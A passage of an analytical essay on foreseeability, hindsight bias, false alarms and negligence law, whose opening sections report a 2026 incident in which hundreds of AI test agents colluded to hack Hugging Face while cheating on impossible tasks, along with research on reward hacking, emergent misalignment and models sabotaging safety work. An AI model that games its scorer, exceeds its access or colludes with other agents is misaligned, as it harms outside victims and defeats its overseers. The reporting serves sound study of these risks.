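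The independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit group that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents wrote and did. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold clues about how the scorer worked.

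METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admitted that, while negotiating the text, they considered how to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR stands by its findings and says it mentioned every removal that was important to them. It was not asked to check OpenAI's own report, so the table above relies on the company's account.

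OpenAI blamed four behaviours: cheating on tasks (which researchers call reward hacking), persisting with hopeless ones, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. Reward hacking had been in the literature for ten years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, explains how a system rewarded for a measurable result may find a way to get the reward without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its cameras. One of the six, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI. The company illustrated its August account with a boat-racing program from the same period, which circled to collect points instead of finishing the course.

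A better match is in the system card for o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. In one hacking exercise, a fault in the test setup kept the target from starting, so the model explored the surrounding network and got the answer through a badly configured service. OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting. But it also wrote that "when that goal proved impossible", the model "gathered more resources", and that this showed elements of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as access and resources.

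That sentence in the o1 card could also summarize the July 2026 incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The o1 card is a grade 2 warning from the company that later had the accident, and it identifies the impossible task as the trigger. It doesn't describe harm to an outside victim, because o1 never left the test network.

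The other two patterns had weaker warnings. Researchers had published experiments on secret collusion between AI agents by 2024, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, lists collusion among the main ways groups of agents could do harm. These warnings are grade 1 for what happened. No published forecast seems to have described anything close to hundreds of agents dividing up the work of attacking a company unrelated to their tasks.

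### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of flaws. He also says that the company has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

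The decade of warnings is the weaker half of Bonta's argument. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which OpenAI staff helped write, discusses cyberattacks at length but is mostly about people using AI as a weapon. Its warnings do not cover an AI that attacks somebody because it is trying to pass a test, which is a different kind of harm and needs different precautions. The other half of Bonta's argument is strong, because he can point to the o1 card and the signs from May onwards, all of which are in OpenAI's own records.

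OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Their dates matter more than the total. If many came before July, it is very hard to argue that the break-in was a surprise. But if OpenAI found most of them by searching its old records afterwards, they show only what it could have known. Bonta complains that the company has so far given him little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

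Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was uniquely careless, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the break-in that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But it is close to an admission that the harm was foreseeable.

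OpenAI had also deliberately tested its models without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. There is a decent argument for this, since a developer that tests only a restrained model may underestimate what it has built. But the company was relying on the test environment to contain the models, and the actual risk was apparently far greater than the one it had knowingly accepted, much as de Zwart's officials accept a permitted outcome.

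### A result that experts did not expect

Researchers have better evidence than memory of whether one finding about AI was a surprise. The finding comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

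The researchers then asked the modified GPT-4o questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what somebody might do when bored. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions they had selected were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised leading Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure overstates how often the model behaved like this.

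The comparison groups make the result strange. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did a model trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it to teach a security class. Flawed code alone was evidently not enough to produce the effect. The examples apparently had to show an assistant giving it, without saying so, to a user who trusted the assistant.

Before releasing the paper, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the true ones mixed in among plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the true results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Nazis and the hostility to humans. Because they did not know which results were real, hindsight bias could not affect their answers. No other case so far has evidence of this kind. Rubin, Goldenheim and Gottlieb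 all described their earlier expectations after the event.

A survey of experts cannot show that nobody could have predicted the result. The experiment was cheap, and OpenAI let paying customers fine-tune GPT-4o, so researchers could have run it. There was also a hint in 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. But agreeing to requests it should refuse is very different from expressing contempt for humanity unprompted, and nobody had much reason to look for the latter. Betley's group came across it while studying whether models can describe their own trained habits. Like Farman's imaginary risk assessor in 1965, a careful researcher in 2024 might have asked what else fine-tuning changes without guessing the answer.

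The effect soon stopped being surprising, as other groups produced it with other kinds of bad data. One group found a single direction in a model's internal activity that seems to control it. The survey article *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding this direction to a normal model produced up to 50 per cent misaligned answers, and that removing it from a misaligned model corrected the problem. The effect is still hard to measure consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers depends on which model judges them and where the researchers set the threshold, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

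In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reported that a model that learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks during training also became more deceptive in other ways and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Experts had found this kind of result astonishing in early 2025, but by the end of that year there was a published warning that rewarding cheating can have wider effects. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that the training behind its July model had rewarded some complex cheating, which it thinks may have contributed to what the agents did. It is uncertain whether such wider effects explain the break-in, since the agents mostly seem to have been cheating on their tests, on a very large scale.

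### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the first-named author of *Concrete Problems*. Companies selling shares in the United States must list the risks to their business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this list takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the list, compared with 15,600 in the same section of Facebook's IPO filing.

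Much of it concerns ordinary threats to Anthropic, such as losing key staff. The harms to other people that it lists include these:

- People could use AI models to build deadly weapons.
- Its products could play a part in cyberattacks.
- They could help to spread dangerous misinformation.
- AI systems working with less supervision could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
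- The technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic also says several of these disasters could happen because its models might improve faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place, so parts of the list are grade 2. The company could hardly say after any such disaster that it had not considered the possibility.

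It is harder to tell from the filing what Anthropic really expects. The founders tell investors that the company exists largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so describing those dangers is part of the sales pitch as well as a legal precaution. The list is also so long that a regulator would learn little from it about where to start. The passage on independent action describes what AI systems could do, although Anthropic had already said that its own models had hacked real systems during testing. The SEC faulted Facebook for describing the misuse of data as merely possible after it had happened. Anthropic is in a better position because it had made its incidents public.

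Amodei has been more specific outside the filing. According to Ortutay, he warned in September 2026 that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months. This is a grade 3 warning, with a kind of harm, a mechanism and a date. The period he gave ends in September 2027.

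## False alarms, hindsight and what the cases can prove

Nobody can judge Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents until the period he gave has run out. The cases of leaded petrol, OxyContin and the break-in at Hugging Face, where harm followed warnings, don't show how likely his is to come true. In each case, people started from the harm and looked back for warnings, and that kind of search misses warnings about harms that never happened.

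### Two proportions

People who argue about foreseeability often confuse two proportions. The documented share is the share of harms that somebody had warned of, and the hit rate is the share of warnings that came true. The two can be far apart.

Suppose 200 new technologies come into use and 100 of them attract a serious warning. Twenty of the 200 later do serious harm, and 18 of those 20 had attracted a warning.

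| | Did harm | Did no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious warning | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| No serious warning | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 20 disasters, 18, or 90 per cent, were documented in advance. A committee of inquiry that read the files on all 20 would probably conclude that the authorities should have listened. But an official who received the 100 warnings as they came in would have seen only 18 come true, and if she had banned every technology on her list, she would have been wrong 82 times.

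The warnings were still useful to her, because a technology with a warning was nine times as likely to do harm as one without (18 per cent against 2 per cent). Whether she should have acted on a warning depends on what the precaution cost. Suppose each harm costs $100 million and a precaution always prevents it. For a technology with a warning, the precaution saves $18 million on average, so it is worth buying at $10 million but not at $30 million. At $30 million she would have been right to do nothing, even though people had documented 90 per cent of the disasters in advance.

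A collection of disasters covers only the left-hand column of the table. The 18 and the 2 in that column are enough to calculate the documented share, but the hit rate also depends on the 82 warnings that came to nothing. Collecting more disasters would not reveal those warnings. This is selection bias, an error caused by how the cases are chosen, and it affects both the European Environment Agency's case histories and Bezemer's list of people who foresaw the crash.

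### What counts as a warning

The example depends on what counts as "serious". One researcher might count any published worry, including a line in a magazine or a lawyer's list of risks, while another might accept only detailed forecasts. With the same 200 technologies and 20 harms, they might get figures like these.

| What counts as a warning | Technologies with a warning | Harms among them | Documented share | Hit rate | Risk without a warning |
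|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published worry | 190 | 19 | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| A serious warning | 100 | 18 | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| A detailed forecast | 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% | about 7% |

The loosest standard gives the highest documented share, but its warnings don't help predict harm, because nearly every technology has one and those that do are no more likely to cause harm than those that don't. A researcher who starts from a disaster is tempted to use a looser standard, because if he finds no detailed forecast he can usually find a published worry. Grading warnings by specificity helps him resist this. The figures in the table's last row are a guess, though, and real detailed forecasts may do worse, since each added detail could be wrong.

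Neither proportion matters if the claim is that nobody predicted the harm. Bush's statement about the levees would be just as untrue if engineers had wrongly predicted fifty other breaches. The hit rate matters when the defence is that the warning was one of many and nobody could have acted on them all. Testing that defence requires knowing how many other warnings there were, and that number tends to be missing, as it is for Purdue's sales notes and the accounts that OpenAI suspended in 2025.

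### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

The precautionary principle holds that regulators may restrict something that looks dangerous before anyone has proved it harmful. Its critics say this leads to a lot of needless regulation. The Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of this for its 2001 volume, but no suitable ones emerged.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed specialists to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, meaning regulation of a risk that did not exist. They accepted four as false positives. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a longer account by Hansen and Tickner in the Agency's 2013 volume, lists all 88 cases with the verdict on each.

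Their definition requires that regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, and that later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. Bans, restrictions and warning labels count as measures, but a decision to study the risk further does not.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
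|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The critics' list was poor. It included second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, PCBs and the destruction of the ozone layer, and Hansen and his colleagues were right to remove these. But their figure of four is so low partly because of how they set up the test.

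The MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, is one of the clearest false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link with autism, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link, and ten of the 1998 study's authors withdrew their support for its findings. The case does not count as a false positive, because no government restricted the vaccine.

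The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem. Proving that something is harmless is very difficult, and Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". A false alarm can therefore stay undecided for decades. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false positives (41 per cent of the list) instead of four. The true number is presumably somewhere between the two.

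Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, attacked the other large group. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought that testing the precautionary principle against past cases was an excellent idea, but said that Hansen's group had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected to several of their reasons:

- They took the lack of a known safe dose as a sign that the risk was real.
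- They treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as if they were true values.
- They used an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dangers of dioxin were real.
- They read statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as proof of cause.

By such standards a risk that does not exist can pass as real, so finding few false positives would be no surprise. Cox's objection is strong for a case like dioxin in soil and weaker for acid rain, where a US government programme reported in 1996 that pollution had damaged some forests. But the damage it confirmed was in highly sensitive places, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, and most forests were not known to have suffered. The critics had complained partly about heavy regulation of small risks. Hansen's group mentioned this complaint at the start of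 their paper, but their definition of a false positive covers only risks that turned out not to exist.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. Their conclusion that the fear of false positives is misplaced goes too far. The 88 cases are accusations against regulators, so four out of 88 is neither a documented share nor a hit rate. The figure also comes from a world in which regulators rarely act on thin evidence. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that rule-making is slow and that agencies have concentrated on avoiding needless action. The official in the invented example would also have made few mistakes of this kind if she had acted only when she was nearly certain, but that would not tell her how many she would make by acting on all 100 warnings.

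### The swine flu of 1976

One of the four accepted cases is a mistaken warning that was as specific as any in the older industrial files. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in the pandemic of 1918 and 1919.

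Hansen and Tickner explain why the experts took this so seriously. New strains typically appeared at a low level towards the end of one flu season and came back as an epidemic in the next, and no new strain was known to have appeared without a major epidemic following. One theory held that big epidemics came every eleven years. The last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another was nearly due. Another theory held that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and almost sixty had passed since 1918. The warning specified the harm, how it would spread, the likely victims and the season, so it is grade 3.

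President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The programme reached about 40 million people out of 200 million. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among other people. Officials suspended the programme, and the flu never came back. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million.

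Some people had doubted the warning. British researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Henry Waxman, the congressman who questioned Greenspan 32 years later, suggested that the vaccine makers might make huge profits. If the epidemic had arrived, historians would now quote the three theories as proof that everyone should have known, and the doubters would look foolish.

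The decision to prepare a vaccine is nonetheless hard to fault. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic cost $3.9 billion. A vaccine that could prevent losses on that scale was worth $135 million if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 to 4 per cent. The true threshold was higher, because a real vaccine prevents only part of the loss and nobody had accounted for Guillain-Barré syndrome, but most experts in the spring of 1976 would have put the chance well above it. A precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary, and similarly, an official who ignores a warning that comes true has not necessarily been unreasonable.

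### Alarms and forecasts that people have scored

To measure a hit rate, one has to start with a list of warnings and find out what became of each. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to doing this. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, describes how he assessed 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Edward Lawless had compiled the list in the 1970s, so Mazur could judge the alarms with about thirty more years of science. He found 18 valid and 13 not, a hit rate of 58 per cent.

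This is a lot better than the invented 18 per cent, but the 31 alarms had all become controversies in the press, so most had presumably passed some test of plausibility. A warning in a memo to a sales director or a comment in a docket would not be on the list. Mazur also found a way to tell true alarms from false ones early on. Alarms that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups, while the amount of press coverage made no difference. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the case against the pesticide DDT, was an exception, because she was not working at a scientific institution.

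Deciding whether an old alarm was false is partly a matter of judgment. In 1959 Americans were alarmed about cranberries contaminated with a weedkiller that was said to cause cancer. The reviewer calls this a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner say the question is still unsettled.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true, and experts did barely better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Warnings of harm are predictions about effects, so this finding counts against their reliability.

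In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 forecasts for the rest of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that well over half failed to come true in time. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50 per cent or fewer in every other field. These were mostly forecasts of inventions, so they are only indirect evidence about harms, but they suggest that a success rate from one field may not hold in another.

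In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published an assessment of predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. Some journalists and reformers, but not the people developing the telephone system or experts on policing, had expected it to defeat crime. According to Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, Pool found that some forecasts were good and some bad, and that it was hard to say what set the good forecasters apart. The best of them had considered the technology and the market together, which few people did. An engineer who knows what a device can do may not know who will buy it or what for. The FDA made a similar mistake with OxyContin when it understood how the tablet released the drug but not what drug users would want from it.

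Book and Frontani, with a class of students at Elon University, applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet that appeared between 1993 and 1995, many of them in *The New York Times* and *Wired* magazine. They sorted the predictions into nine themes. The security and privacy theme included the prediction that the internet would not protect people's privacy, which is a grade 1 warning of what later happened at Facebook. But it appeared alongside confident predictions of a more democratic world, a cashless society and much better schools, and a reader in 1995 had no obvious reason to pick it out.

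Pool also noticed that visionary predictions about the telephone stopped once many homes had one. If this is generally true, people speculate most about a technology when they know least about it, and turn to practical questions just as evidence of its effects begins to accumulate.

People collect bad predictions too. American Heritage's *Hindsight Foresight and No Sight* quotes a friend who told Theodore Vail not to give up an honourable job for "a damned old Yankee notion" called a telephone. Vail became the most important executive in the history of the telephone company AT&T. People repeat stories like this because the warning was so wrong. A book of them would make all warnings look silly, and a book of disasters has the opposite effect.

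### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

A second problem with looking backwards is that the reader of an old warning already knows how things turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first tested the effect of this knowledge in experiments he published in 1975 (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*).

In the main experiment, Israeli students read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace treaty. Some students estimated how likely each outcome was. Others read the same account but were also told, in one added sentence, which outcome had "really" happened. Different groups were told different outcomes, so most were told a false one.

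In Fischhoff's experiments, students who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of beating the Gurkas, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Students told that the Gurkas had won gave them a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who did not know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events. In every one, people who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

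The outcome students heard also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, those who had heard of a British victory gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who had heard of a Gurka victory gave it 4.11. This is a serious problem for anyone reading a docket or a company's emails after a disaster, because the sentence that predicted the disaster stands out and the reader may assume that it stood out at the time.

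Trying to ignore the outcome did not help much. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they had never heard it, the rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked a third group to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had answered, the rise was 8.7 points. In a related study, people made predictions before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher odds than they had to the things that happened. Such memory errors are the reason not to accept later recollections as advance warnings.

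### A flood precaution, before and after the flood

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether hindsight affects judgments of blame. Seventy-six students at Stanford University heard a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge built by the city of Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, when ice or loose boats might jam under it and flood the land upstream. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year.

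Actors read nearly the same testimony to every group. One group heard it as part of a planning meeting and decided what the city should do. The other groups heard it as part of a trial, in which the city had not hired anyone, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing.

At the planning meeting, 24 per cent of the students (6 out of 25) voted to hire an operator. At the trial, 57 per cent (29 out of 51) held that the city should have hired one. The judge warned half of the trial group about hindsight and told them to imagine how things might have gone differently. This advice made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58 per cent of the rest.

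The evidence in the recording included a memo from the city's own disaster commission that described how ice and debris could cause a flood and recommended considering a winter operator. This is a grade 2 advance warning, and the city had certainly received it. Three-quarters of the people who heard about it before any flood still decided not to act. They had reasonable grounds, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, and never as high as the new bridge. Proof that someone received a documented warning is therefore not enough to show that they were careless.

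Kamin and Rachlinski note that their participants were students who decided alone, while real jurors deliberate, and that nobody had told the students which side had the burden of proof. They add that a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame, and that the mistake may have been in foresight, if people tend to think that what has never happened never will. The case was also close. The two most common estimates of the risk, 5 and 15 per cent, fell on either side of the threshold, so a small shift in opinion was enough to change the verdict.

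### How large the effect is

Two reviews of the research found that hindsight bias is fairly modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are nearly the same on different scales, and mean roughly that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of those who don't. The effect was larger for almanac-style questions than for real events and case histories, and attempts to reduce it did not work.

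Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two smaller ones, in 2024 and 2025, which also looked at symptoms of depression, failed. The large reviews make it unlikely that the whole effect is an illusion, but the failures are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers from 1975. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that the bias occurs in a wide variety of real settings and that warning people about it does not discernibly reduce it. Helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might do more.

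Changing one's mind after a disaster is not always bias. Suppose an engineer in Duluth thinks there is a three in four chance that the yearly risk of a flood is 5 per cent, and a one in four chance that it is 20 per cent. Her average is 8.75 per cent, just under the threshold, so she advises against an operator. If a flood then comes in the first winter, the higher figure becomes more likely, and by Bayes' rule her average rises to about 13.6 per cent. She should now recommend an operator, though her earlier advice was also right. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have never worked out systematically when an outcome is evidence of how large the risk was.

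To keep the outcome from affecting how old warnings are graded, a researcher could mix docket comments about harms that happened with others about harms that didn't, and have specialists grade them without telling them the outcomes. Betley's group similarly mixed their real results with plausible invented ones. This would be harder with historical cases, since any specialist would recognise asbestos. It might work for obscure products, or for warnings about technologies whose effects are still unknown.

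### Picking out the right warning

Fischhoff took part of his idea from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. After Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, many people blamed the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, or President Franklin Roosevelt for missing the signs. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls that Wohlstetter showed how hindsight had led people to blame them for overlooking signals "buried in noise", meaning all the other information that pointed somewhere else or nowhere. As Fischhoff quotes her, a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

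The financial crisis is a good example of how false alarms make accurate warnings harder to recognize. In the mid-2000s an official could read Baker on house prices, Rajan on bankers' incentives, and Krugman and Summers on the danger that foreign governments would sell their American debt. All four had good credentials and sensible arguments. The official could have safely ignored the warning about foreign governments, but that is obvious only in hindsight.

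Wohlstetter's argument is a fair defence for someone who had many warnings and no good way to rank them, but a poor one for someone who had already picked out the right warning before the harm. The FDA's staff had read the whole docket on e-cigarettes, including comments from people who thought flavours harmless, and wrote 17 pages on why flavoured products should come off the market. Three months before Kogan created his app, Facebook's managers had decided to end developers' access to friends' data. In both cases, people inside the organisation had separated the signal from the noise without the help of hindsight. Documents that show this are better evidence against a claim of surprise than any number of disasters that were merely preceded by a warning.

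Wohlstetter did not think better intelligence would solve the problem. She wrote that people have to accept uncertainty, and that because nothing can provide certainty, "our plans must work without it." In March 1976 a member of the committee advising on swine flu proposed a plan of roughly this kind, which was to make the vaccine, store it, and start injections only if the disease reappeared. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought people would die before the vaccine reached them. They might have been right if there had been an epidemic, but none came, so the stored vaccine would have caused no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

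## How courts decide what was foreseeable, and the argument over AI

Judges and juries also have to decide whether somebody should have acted on a warning, nearly always after the harm has happened. In English-speaking countries, most people who sue over accidental harm claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge University, sets out what the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove in an American court. The defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused an injury, and the link between the two must be close enough for liability to be fair. Abungu explains that courts consider foreseeability when they decide on duty, breach and the closeness of the link, which lawyers call proximate cause or scope of liability.

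### Duty, breach and scope

The best-known case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Two railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away. *Changes Are Coming* (Stegmaier and Alexander, 2026) quotes his requirement that a plaintiff show "possibilities of danger so many and apparent" as to entitle her to protection. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone owes care to the public at large, and that juries should consider foreseeability later, when they decide how far liability extends.

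American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that question, but most states keep it there. This matters to plaintiffs because judges decide on duty, and a judge who finds none can end a case before a jury hears it.

To decide breach, jurors weigh how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. The drawbridge in Duluth that Kamin and Rachlinski described to their students posed this type of problem. Jurors need not find that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get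 equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The friends were equally careless, though they will owe very different sums.

To decide the scope of liability, courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The exact course of events need not have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys fell in and was badly burned. He won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

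A year later the Court of Appeal set a limit in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals. It sank without hurting anyone, but a minute or two later the heat changed the cover chemically and the liquid erupted over a man nearby. The court accepted that a splash might have been foreseen, but it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the man lost his case. He would probably have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid". As with the levees of New Orleans, whether the harm counts as foreseeable depends on how one describes it, and courts have no fixed rule for choosing the description.

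### When nobody could have known

Manufacturers sometimes argue that a danger was unknowable when they sold the product, which is called the "state of the art" defence. American judges have been strict about this defence, especially in asbestos cases. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with the science and test its own products. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court refused to let asbestos companies use the defence, although it limited that ruling two years later. Most American courts now ask what an expert could have known at the time of sale.

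The European version is the development-risk defence. A 1985 directive makes producers liable for defective products even if they took every care, unless nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive let member states leave the defence out, and Finland and Luxembourg did.

In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, regardless of what the producer's industry knew, as long as the producer could have accessed it. The court's adviser had given the example of a study that a researcher in Manchuria might publish in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find.

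An English judge, Michael Burton, narrowed the defence further in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test that could identify it. Burton ruled that the defence covers only unknown dangers. A supplier who knows that some of its products are dangerous can't use the defence merely because it can't tell which ones.

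The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. It keeps the development-risk defence but extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so an AI company that keeps updating its model probably can't rely on what people knew at launch. Companies will also have to hand over relevant evidence when a plaintiff has a plausible case, and a court will presume the product was defective if they refuse.

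### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station was an unusually hard case because courts disagreed for years about the warning, even though it was precise. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had built four of the station's reactors on ground 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. TEPCO's former executives later argued that the risk had been unpredictable, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

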